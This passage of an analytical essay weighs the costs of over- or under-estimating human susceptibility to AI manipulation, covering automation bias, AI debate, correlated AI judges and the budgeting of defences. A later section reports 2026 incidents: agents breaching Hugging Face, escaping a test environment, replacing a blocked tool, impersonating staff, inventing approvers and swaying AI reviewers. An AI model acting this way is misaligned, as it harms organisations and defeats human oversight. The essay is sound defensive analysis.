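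The dispute remains open, but a planner can avoid the worst outcome by testing any training on true messages as well as false ones. Better designs may also help. In the preprint, paying people for correct answers improved their judgement without making them more suspicious. In *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and Maertens (2024) added practice with feedback to *Bad News*. Players' tendency to call news false rose by 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for people who only played the game. Their ability to tell true from false improved by just 0.06, so the exercises did more to limit suspicion than to improve judgement.

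### Losing useful persuasion

A planner who thinks the public can't resist AI arguments may want to stop AI systems from arguing at all, which would also prevent them from talking people out of false beliefs. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis covering 27,996 people, found that attempts to reduce such beliefs had a small average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Fact-checking and tailoring the reply to the person's specific belief were among the practices that could raise the effect above 0.3. AI systems can do both cheaply for many people, which is probably one reason the conversations run by Costello and colleagues worked so well. The University of Bath reports that AI-written explanations can also help people spot misleading information, so a ban on AI persuasion would remove a defence against manipulation.

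In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's arguments for right answers raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, and its arguments for wrong answers lowered it by 15. If a lost right answer does as much harm as a gained one does good, then by a rough estimate, blocking all of Claude's arguments would help only if more than 12/(12 + 15), or about 44%, of them were for wrong answers. A rule that blocked only the misleading arguments would be much better, if it were enforceable.

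Enforcing a rule against AI manipulation means letting somebody decide which arguments are misleading. In early 2024, for example, GPT-4 would readily rebut the claim that the 2020 American election was stolen but refused to argue for it. Little is lost when the claim is false, but on a question where informed people disagree, the same policy would give only one side skilled help with its arguments. Governments and large companies are also likely to have the most capable AI systems, so some sceptics of the 2024 alarm about AI manipulation thought that AI was more likely to drown out dissent than to spread it. Letting those institutions decide what counts as manipulation would make it easier for them to drown out dissent.

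Nobody hears the arguments that such a rule prevents. But a planner can at least list what the rule would block, including health campaigns, debunking and criticism of the government, and ask how often people use AI for each.

### When any argument might be an attack

Warnings can also make people suspect that every good argument may be a trick, which gives them a reason not to evaluate arguments. They then have only their existing beliefs and their opinion of the source to judge claims by. Of Mercier's three checks, only evaluating the argument can move someone from a false belief to a true one when the truth is unwelcome.

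That would probably make political disagreements harder to resolve. In the studies that Pfänder and Altay combined, people were much more sceptical of headlines that favoured the other side, by 0.78 standard deviations. If warnings lead people to rely even more on their existing beliefs, belief in the other side's true claims will fall most.

Some evidence suggests that suspicion spreads like this. Altay and Acerbi cite one experiment in which alarming stories about deepfakes made people more sceptical of real videos as well as fake ones, and another in which hearing political elites talk about fake news lowered people's trust in the media and their belief in true news. But such experiments usually measure reactions within minutes, and none of this shows that a whole public has stopped listening to arguments.

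Propagandists may even want this result. On one account, disinformation is meant less to change minds than to make people distrust what they read online, so that they can't use the internet to organise politically. A government that exaggerates the danger would then be helping the propagandists. Politicians can also exploit the distrust, as some did when they dismissed accurate reporting as "fake news".

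### What stops and what lingers

Spending on defences usually ends when the budget does, although a fact-checking organisation or a government unit may look for new ways to justify its existence. The extra doubt from a single warning can disappear within a week, as it did in the American follow-up. Regular warnings would keep renewing that doubt, and in the preprint on training, people were still more inclined to call things false three to four weeks later.

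Restrictions last until someone repeals them, which may be long after the evidence has stopped supporting them. Repeal also doesn't recover what people missed in the meantime. For example, someone whom an AI could have persuaded to get vaccinated may already have caught the disease.

A general habit of distrust could last longer than the other harms, because the usual way to correct a mistaken alarm is to tell people it was mistaken. People who have learned to treat official statements and expert arguments as possible manipulation have little reason to believe the correction. How long the habit would last is unknown, so planners should be wary of leaving it out of S just because the measured effects of one warning are brief. They can reduce the risk by making warnings specific. "Callers are using AI to imitate your relatives and ask for money" gives people something to check without telling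 them to distrust everything else they hear.

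## What it costs to assume human overseers are easy to manipulate

A company that thinks its engineers are easy to manipulate can stop relying on their judgment. It might move approvals to an automated checker, or keep asking engineers to approve changes but give them only enough time to sign. If the engineers would have resisted manipulation, the company has given up a working safeguard unnecessarily.

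Removing overseers also means losing people who catch honest mistakes, such as an agent about to delete the wrong folder. A reviewer whom a persuasive agent could fool may still be good at this. In the break-even formula, a safeguard that removes overseers therefore needs a large S for what only robust reviewers would have caught, and a larger C for the honest mistakes that even gullible reviewers would have caught.

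### What else the company loses

A planner who fears manipulation may want to limit contact between overseers and the AI system, perhaps by rotating reviewers every week so that it can't win their trust. Ditz and colleagues list four things that effective overseers need: knowledge of the system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and suitable motives. Rotation may help reviewers keep control of their own actions, but it leaves them knowing too little about the system to notice when it behaves oddly.

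Managers may also stop believing what overseers tell them. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents hide something in 5% of cases, and that engineers report 60% of those and raise false alarms in 3% of the rest. An engineer's warning then has about a 51% chance of being right. A manager who thinks someone could talk engineers into a false warning in another 20% of cases would put the chance at 12%, and might well ignore the warning. If the manager is wrong about the engineers, the company loses most of the value of their reports.

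The assumption can also hold back research on scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Much of this research tests whether people judge better with some kind of help. A funder who has decided that people can't judge has little reason to pay for those tests, and without them nobody will find out if the funder is wrong.

### Automation bias

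The best evidence for doubting overseers concerns automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Both can happen without anyone trying to persuade them.

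*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes measuring errors of commission by counting how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing the system's wrong answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with US Army cadets at West Point on an identification task. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. But the cadets were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice, so their training may have made them more stubborn as well as more careful.

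These rates are far below the roughly 80% in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, partly because that figure covers only people who chose to consult the assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If a company's engineers can approve a request with one button but must fill in a form to reject it, their approval rate will therefore reflect the screen's design more than their own judgment.

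The West Point study didn't measure errors of omission, which may matter more for oversight. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) points out that an AI given a narrow task may fail to mention an unexpected hazard, and that a person who trusts the AI is then poorly placed to notice.

### Green's critique

Lawmakers often assume that human oversight works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and policy documents and concluded that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require. The stricter policies require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that people can override the algorithm, understand it, and avoid depending on it. Green finds problems with all three requirements. American judges often override algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and these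 overrides typically make decisions worse. Explanations can increase people's trust in an algorithm even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

Green also objects that a useless check does harm. It reassures the public about algorithms that an agency shouldn't be using, and it moves the blame to whoever was supposed to catch the mistake. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

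This is the strongest argument for writing overseers off, and a little algebra shows when it succeeds. Suppose a reviewer stops a share c of harmful decisions, but the reassurance of having a reviewer leads an organisation to use the system more freely, which increases the number of harmful decisions by a share g. The number that get through is then (1 − c)(1 + g) times what it would have been without the reviewer, so the reviewer makes things worse if

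g > c / (1 − c).

A reviewer who stops half of the harmful decisions does net harm only if false assurance more than doubles the number of such decisions. A reviewer who stops 5%, roughly what Anthropic's human testers would have added behind its classifier, does net harm if false assurance increases that number by just over 5%.

Much of Green's evidence comes from tools that make predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Governments adopt these tools because they predict better than people do, so it isn't surprising that people who overrule them often do worse. An engineer who knows that a folder holds the only copy of the backups is in a better position to overrule an agent, because the agent may not have that information about the company.

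Green also mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate. An evaluation found that they were able to override many of its errors. The software maintainer who refused an AI agent's malicious code is a similar example. It is hard to say how common such cases are, because an override that prevents harm seldom leads to an investigation.

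Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that any human oversight they propose will work, and to get public approval for the result. The article explicitly rejects the conclusion that algorithms should run unsupervised.

### People as judges of AI debates

Overseers might do better if they didn't have to rely on one AI system's account. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed "debate", in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

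Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Some judges instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but a more persuasive lone adviser made them less accurate. If people respond in the same way, a persuasive system is much more dangerous when nobody argues against it.

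Later experiments used judges who already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and made sure that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each kind of help. (For Khan and colleagues, "before" means judges who had no help.)

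| Judges | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Khan and colleagues) | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| AI systems (Khan and colleagues) | 48 → 54 | 48 → 76 |
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | 61 → 60 | 63 → 70 |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | 51 → 49 | 41 → 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 84 → 77 | 85 → 79 |

Debate helped people in all three studies, although the newest result is weaker than it looks. The debate group began at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so anything that made its answers more random would have looked like an improvement. Its score after debate, 58%, isn't clearly better than guessing because the group had only about 90 people. The much larger gain in 2024 probably came largely from the verified quotations, which judges could trust whoever was arguing.

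The results for single advisers could lead a planner to conclude that people are easy to manipulate. When a lone adviser argued against a correct answer in the COVID-19 experiment, people abandoned it 51% of the time. But they abandoned a wrong answer 75% of the time when the adviser argued against it, so they could partly tell good arguments from bad. Adding an opposing adviser helped people resist the bad arguments. Those with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with one adviser and 9% of sessions with a debate.

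These experiments don't show that people are better judges than AI systems. People beat AI judges in 2024, but in the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs got 78.5% right after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people. In the newest study, commercial AI judges scored between 79% and 96% after a debate, but they already knew most of the answers, so this barely tested whether they could supervise something they didn't understand. When the researchers instructed half of the AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic, the judges were right 51% to 61% of the time overall, much like the people.

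Real overseers also tend to know that the system is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 participants that GPT-4 was usually right. The model could answer 75% of the questions correctly. Reading arguments for both answers before talking to the model made people more accurate when it was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when those answers were wrong.

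The benefits may also shrink over time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, in which debate worked best but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that a busy official who sees two AI systems contradict each other may dismiss it as the sort of mistake AI systems sometimes make. These are reasons to keep retesting overseers, including automated ones.

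### Automated checkers with the same blind spots

A company that gives up on its engineers usually hands their decisions to other AI systems, and may use several to be safe. But several checkers are worth less than they seem if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges decide which of two answers was better. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

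n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these ten, that is about 3.5.

Better models had more strongly correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If each is wrong 8% of the time, a second model will repeat about 62% of the first one's mistakes (7.7 × 8%), compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

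A checker may also share the faults of the system it is checking. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. An AI judge accepted many wrong answers from weaker models because it would have given the same answers itself, especially when the same company had made both models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of the same problem in clinical texts, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

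People sometimes make the same mistakes as AI systems. Anthropic's testers were even less likely to refuse the dangerous commands its classifier had missed than to refuse dangerous commands in general.

### Why overseers are hard to bring back

A company that dismisses overseers it needed may take years to recover, even after it realises its mistake, whereas a company that keeps unnecessary overseers can dismiss them next month.

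The first difficulty is maintaining overseers' skills. Green cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", which argued that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and erode people's skills. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that hospitals must therefore maintain pathologists' expertise even as AI takes over more of their work, because people can't oversee diagnoses they couldn't make themselves.

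The reviewing jobs also tend to disappear. Suppose a company has ten experienced reviewers, a fifth of those remaining leave each year, and it doesn't replace them. After three years it will have about five, none of whom has reviewed anything in that time. Their budget will probably have gone to something else, and whoever wants it back will have to show that the reviewers would have caught something, which is hard without recent reviews as evidence.

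Nobody seems to have measured how often organisations take back authority they have given to machines, but it is probably rare, because work expands to fit the faster process. If a team's agents made 50 requests a day when an engineer had to approve each one, and make 5,000 a day now that a classifier approves them, restoring the old rule would take 100 times as many engineers. Otherwise the company would have to slow its agents down, and by then its customers may depend on their speed.

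A company can avoid much of this by having engineers keep judging a random 1% of requests without seeing the classifier's output. This will directly prevent very little harm, but it keeps some people in practice and shows what they catch that the classifier misses. It is most useful to a company that isn't sure whether it still needs its overseers.

### Remove, protect or duplicate

A planner with doubtful overseers can take them out of a decision, help them make it better, or add a second check.

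Removing human overseers is right when the decision follows fixed rules and tests have shown the system to be more reliable than the person. Green accepts mostly or entirely automated decisions under those conditions, and warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. Recchia and colleagues summarise a review of 106 experiments that supports this. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse, but when the person was better, the two together did better than either alone.

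Anthropic's routine permission prompts probably meet the test for removal, especially since its users seem to review plans more carefully than single commands. But the 106 experiments measured average performance, mostly on ordinary tasks. They don't show that a company can do without people who can shut a system down when it does something nobody tested for.

Protecting overseers makes more sense when they know something the system doesn't, or could check its claims if they had the time and the means. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone, but could increase it otherwise. This fits the experience of the law students in the Los Angeles court study, who could click through to the original document.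 For an engineer, applying these findings might mean seeing the list of files a command would delete before the agent's reason for deleting them.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that designers tend to overlook the overseer's job. Even the best interface won't help someone who has 300 requests to review in a morning, or whose manager complains about every refusal. Green doubts that training and design can ever fully solve the problem, so a company that relies on them should measure whether its overseers have improved. If they haven't, the company is still paying for false assurance.

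Duplicating a check is worth the money when a single wrong approval could do severe, permanent damage and the second checker makes different mistakes from the first. It works best if the two decide separately. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, combining people's separate verdicts by vote gave the correct answer 63% of the time, and weighting the votes by confidence raised that to 65%. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. When panels of identical AI judges had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right.

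Variety helps, but it isn't enough. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel went from being worth about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three of the leading models without the others. The researchers suggest measuring both accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers. A company could do the same with an engineer and a classifier by giving both the same few hundred requests and counting the harmful ones that neither stopped.

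## Dividing effort between manipulation and hard-power scenarios

Money a company spends on protecting its engineers from manipulation can't also go to patching its servers. If it misjudges how easily people are manipulated, it will therefore also spend too much or too little on defences against hacking, weapons and machines. A few safeguards are cheap enough to buy without knowing how easily people are manipulated, so a planner can fund those first and then divide the rest of the budget.

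### Safeguards worth having under either error

| Safeguard | If people are robust | If people are easy to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| A second approval for acts that nobody can undo | Takes a few minutes of a colleague's time, but still catches honest mistakes | The agent has to convince two people |
| Confirmation through a separate channel | Takes as long as a phone call | An impostor fails, however convincing the message |
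| A source of information that doesn't run through the AI | Costs anything from a few seconds to an analyst's salary, but still catches the AI's honest errors | People can discover that a claim is false |
| A delay before major grants of power | Loses the benefits of the new arrangement during the wait | Other people have time to object |

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 requests a month, ten of them for actions that can't be undone. A second approval for those ten, at ten minutes each, takes 100 minutes a month. If engineers give way to one manipulation attempt in ten, an independent second approval stops 90% of the attempts that got past the first. If the second engineer gives way in half the cases where the first did, it still stops 50%. Requiring a second approval for all 1,000 requests would take 167 hours a month and would probably teach both engineers to approve requests without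 reading them.

A second person can also make it easier to refuse. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people went along with a unanimous wrong majority about a third of the time, but only 5% to 10% of the time when one other person dissented.

A company can confirm a request through a separate channel, for example by phoning the supposed sender on a number it already had. This also stops an intruder who has stolen a colleague's password, so it helps in hard-power scenarios. It does nothing if the real colleague sent the request after being bribed or persuaded.

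The price of independent information varies most. An engineer can have the operating system list the files a command would delete, which costs almost nothing. A minister may need a staff member who reads the original documents and doesn't use the minister's AI system, and that person's salary is justified only if the minister's decisions are important enough.

A required delay suits decisions such as giving an agent administrator rights or putting an AI system in charge of a department's budget. If the rights would save a company $10,000 a month, waiting a month costs it $10,000 once. The delay also gives the effect of persuasion time to fade, unless the AI keeps talking to the same person. Shoppers hardly ever use cooling-off periods, so someone should have the job of looking for objections before the delay ends. The delay should apply only to grants of power, so that a team can take away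 an agent's access immediately.

All four safeguards have low break-even probabilities, but only while they stay narrow. A month's delay before every software update would leave known security holes open and could easily do more damage than the manipulation it prevents.

### Dividing the rest

After these purchases, the planner should put each remaining unit of effort wherever it prevents the most loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten units are left and that each unit spent on a scenario removes about 18% of the loss still expected from it. Spending x units then multiplies the loss by e^(−0.2x). Before any of these units are spent, the expected loss is 10 from the hard-power scenario. For the manipulation scenario, it is 8 if people are easy to manipulate and 2 if they are robust.

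The first unit averts 1.8 if it goes to hard-power defences. If it goes to manipulation defences, it averts 1.5 if people are easy to manipulate and 0.4 if they aren't. Each further unit on the same scenario averts less, so the best split is the one at which the next unit would avert the same amount in either place. If M is the expected manipulation loss and H is the hard-power loss, the units that should go to manipulation are

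x = 5 + 2.5 ln(M/H).

At even odds, M is 5. The three possible plans compare as follows:

| Planner assumes | Units for manipulation | Total loss if people are easy to manipulate | Total loss if people are robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to manipulate | 4.4 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Robust | 1.0 | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| Even odds | 3.3 | 6.8 | 3.6 |

Planning as if people were hard to manipulate when they are easy to manipulate causes 1.6 more harm than the best plan (8.2 − 6.6). The opposite error causes 0.8 more (4.1 − 3.3). Underestimating manipulability is therefore twice as harmful here, but the table leaves out the side harm of manipulation defences. The two errors would be equally bad if the 3.5 extra units spent on those defences did 0.8 points of damage to trust and human judgement, which is less than a quarter of a point per unit.

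The plan based on even odds does almost as well as the best plan in either case. Most of the loss from both errors comes from committing fully to one assumption. The split also isn't very sensitive to the exact probability. If the earlier range for the engineers, about 15% to 40%, applied to the whole budget, manipulation would get between 1.9 and 2.9 units.

Changing the other inputs can change which error is worse:

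| Change to the example | Extra loss from underestimating | Extra loss from overestimating | Side harm that makes them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Manipulation loss is 4 if people are robust | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Manipulation defences are half as effective | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The budget is 20 units | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hard-power loss is 20 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Hard-power loss is 40 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Overestimating is already worse |

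As long as both plans put some effort into each scenario and the defences are equally effective, the ratio between the harms from the two errors is the square root of the ratio between the two manipulation losses, whatever the hard-power loss. In the original example, that is √(8/2), or 2. But when the hard-power loss reaches 40, a planner who thinks people are easy to manipulate should put only 1.0 unit of effort into manipulation defences, and one who thinks they are robust should put in none. Underestimating manipulability then leaves out a unit of manipulation defence that would have helped little, while overestimating it takes that unit from hard-power defences, where it is badly needed.

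To judge which error is worse, a planner needs to know how dangerous hard-power scenarios are, as well as how easily people are manipulated.

### Breaches of real systems in 2026

Several AI agents attacked real systems in 2026 without anyone telling them to. Before then, planners had little except theory and laboratory tests for estimating the chance of such an attack.

The Hugging Face breach is the best documented. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. An agent later combined them with a series of exploits to run code on several of the company's servers. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*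 adds that the agents had been breaking through various systems for two months before anyone realised.

In September, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to the country's healthcare systems. *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?* (Ghoshal, 2026) calls this arguably the first breach of a government network by an AI system. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had left a test environment and hacked two websites and a cybersecurity company's internal systems.

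In another case, a human attacker did very little. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes transcripts that the firm Malbear Labs found in an unprotected directory. For over two weeks, an AI agent attacked a telecommunications provider and 13 organisations it hosted. The operator chose a target range and put three machines off limits, but otherwise mostly sent messages like "Go on". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement. The agent claimed to have reached millions of patient records, although Malbear doesn't say whether it checked this with any victim.

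These incidents should raise a planner's estimate of how often agents will attempt hard-power attacks and how often those attacks will succeed. They are much weaker evidence of how much harm a successful attack would do, because the known damage is small compared with the catastrophes that dominate most hard-power estimates.

These incidents also can't show how much more dangerous hacking is than manipulation, because many of the agents were taking hacking tests and would be expected to hack. Some of the breaches were partly accidents of test design. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm, which builds such tests, invented a company name for a data-theft exercise and later discovered that the name matched a real domain. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that OpenAI and Anthropic "could be" investigating tens of thousands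 of breaches by their agents. That number is too uncertain to justify moving a budget, though it is a good reason to ask the companies for the true one.

Several incidents involved tasks that were impossible or seemed so to the agent, which is easy to prevent. A security adviser quoted by TechCentral.ie blames the Hugging Face attack on roughly 200 impossible tasks. When AISI's agent attacked a software project and its maintainer, the instructions in some runs had wrongly led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution. Checking that a task is possible before assigning it should reduce both hacking and manipulation. It won't eliminate them, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, and it offers no protection against someone like the telecom attacker.

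### What another unit of security buys

A large hard-power loss justifies more spending only if the spending would reduce that loss. The agent in the telecom attack got into machines through flaws catalogued in 2013 and 2020, and reported reaching the patient records through a default password. The credentials used against Hugging Face were public. Organisations that haven't fixed problems like these can still prevent a lot of loss with a little more effort, and AISI likewise thinks standard security practice remains the most effective response.

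Hard-power defences may become less effective over time. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This wouldn't necessarily justify moving money to manipulation. If hard-power defences were half as effective in the budget example, the best split at even odds would still give manipulation 3.3 units. Each unit of weaker defence averts a smaller share of the loss, but it also leaves more loss for the next unit to reduce, and in this example the two effects nearly cancel out.

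### Where the scenarios overlap

Attackers mix manipulation and hard power, which the example treats as separate. In May 2026, hackers targeted METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) reports that they relied heavily on agents to look for weaknesses in its systems and also tried to phish its staff. In AISI's evaluation, one agent needed a person to approve its malicious code, so it invented people to ask for approval.

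Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three similar events in October 2026. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI systems. Another company, Trajectory Labs, was testing how agents would respond to an impossible task. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* gives the details. The agents had to find official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist, and were repeatedly ordered never to give up. On 20 October about 40 of them began probing Epoch's site for administrators' passwords. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for them to write to its staff. Within three hours it had received 487 messages, some in the names of real employees. Nobody had told the agents to hack or impersonate anyone, and they obtained no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch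 didn't verify this.

The agents seem to have used whatever route was open. A planner's response should depend on whether an attack needs both routes or only one.

If an attack needs both a deceived employee and a technical exploit, blocking either one stops it. In the budget example, every unit spent on either defence reduces the expected harm from such an attack by the same share, so the planner can ignore the attack when choosing the split. When one defence is cheaper, the planner should buy that one.

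If either route is enough by itself, closing one will send a determined agent to the other. A company that hardens its servers gains very little if its help desk will still reset anyone's password. It should try to make both routes about equally hard, even if past attackers have preferred one.

An AI system might also need people's help to get hard power. RAND, an American think tank, studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or deliberate warming of the planet. According to The Sociable's summary of the report, the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people to get their help and avoid detection. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist who worked on the study concludes that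 this wouldn't be easy. If all four requirements are necessary, making people harder to manipulate protects against even the most violent scenarios.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI wouldn't have to hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it. If so, an AI would need to deceive people mainly before it took control. Afterwards it could take as long as it liked to build machines to replace its human maintainers. Resisting manipulation would still help, but only if it happened early enough.

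An AI that can act without people has less need to persuade them. The telecom attacker's agent fooled nobody, as far as the transcripts show, and the Hugging Face breach didn't depend on anyone's consent. As agents become more independent, a smaller share of harm should depend on human decisions, unless the powers people still hold become more valuable targets.

*Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) shows that the division of effort depends heavily on whether persuasion within alignment failures counts as manipulation. It estimates that persuasion as a separate problem is a tenth the size of standard alignment failures. But it also guesses that a quarter of catastrophes resembling alignment failure would involve society-wide persuasion, and that almost all would involve some deception. These figures are outdated guesses, and a planner who used the first to split a budget ten to one would be misreading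 the essay, which expects most measures against either problem to help with the other.

Replacing human reviewers with AI doesn't remove the overlap either. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack used AI models to analyse the agents' records. METR's chief scientist said that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed these models, and called the analysis "very credulous". AISI's agent addressed some of its messages to people's AI coding tools. *Inter-Agent Influence* describes how one agent might coerce another by threatening something the other needs to finish its task. The most useful defence may be a source of facts that the agent can't edit, which also helps human reviewers.

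### When to revise the split

AISI had decided that the benefits of giving agents open internet access during tests outweighed the risks. It says that this was acceptable for earlier models, but that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as they improved. A planner can avoid this by writing down in advance what would change the split:

| Observation | Move effort towards |
|---|---|
| More than 5% of engineers approve a harmful request in a realistic drill | Manipulation |
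| An audit finds approvals that an agent got through false claims | Manipulation |
| Reviewers stop consulting anything except the agent's own summary | Manipulation |
| Everyone in a large drill refuses | Hard power |
| Agents complete attacks with less human help than before | Hard power |
| Machines take over work for which an AI system used to need people | Hard power |
| A new model arrives, or an agent gets new access | Neither, until someone has estimated both losses again |

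Under the formula, about 1.7 of the ten units should move to manipulation each time the manipulation loss doubles relative to the hard-power loss, and 1.7 should move back each time it halves. If a drill lowers the probability that people are easy to manipulate from 40% to 5%, manipulation should get 1.3 units instead of 2.9. If an observation changes the estimate of either loss by only a tenth, about a quarter of a unit should move, which may not be worth the disruption.

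An organisation will get most of its evidence about hard-power scenarios from published incidents, but it will have to gather most of its evidence about manipulation itself. If it never runs drills or audits approvals, news of breaches will lead it to steadily shift its budget towards hard power, regardless of how easily its engineers can be manipulated.

### Common mistakes

Planners often count a loss twice. Suppose a planner estimates a loss of 8 from manipulation and 10 from hard power, but both estimates include the same loss of 4 from break-ins that need a deceived employee. The total is then 14, not 18. Double counting hardly affects the split, giving manipulation 4.4 units of effort instead of 4.0, but it makes the whole problem look almost 30% larger when the planner asks for money.

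Accounting for side harm can lead to a less obvious kind of double counting. In the budget example, the 0.8 lost by overestimating manipulability already includes the hard-power protection that the planner gave up. A planner who also counts that lost protection as a harm of each safeguard counts it twice, and will devote too little of the budget to manipulation scenarios.

Treating the worst case as the estimate has the opposite effect. If the probability that people are easy to manipulate is 15%, a planner who prepares as if it were certain will devote 4.4 units to manipulation instead of 1.9, and will lose about 0.5 more on average. It also encourages teams to compete by assuming the worst. If the hard-power team responds with its own worst case and raises its assumed loss from 10 to 40, the effort devoted to manipulation drops to 1.0 unit without any new evidence.

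Some organisations add a unit of effort to their manipulation defences after each alarming story and never remove one, even after a quiet period or a successful drill. An organisation that started with 3.3 units out of ten on manipulation would have 7.3 there after four such stories. At even odds, its expected loss would then be 1.8 above the best plan's, which is worse than either of the original errors. Removing a defence takes more courage than adding one, since whoever removes it will get the blame if something goes wrong. Removal is easier if the organisation sets an expiry date when it adopts the defence, because somebody then has to argue for keeping it.

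## How AI companies and regulators have made this choice

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tests for before releasing a model. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. Neither company knew how easily its future models would manipulate people. OpenAI chose to risk underestimating this, while Google DeepMind chose to risk overestimating it.

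### OpenAI drops persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling dangerous abilities in its models. The framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. A model would get the most dangerous persuasion rating if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Recent models had reached "medium" by the time OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The next level up, "high", would have blocked a release unless safeguards lowered the rating.

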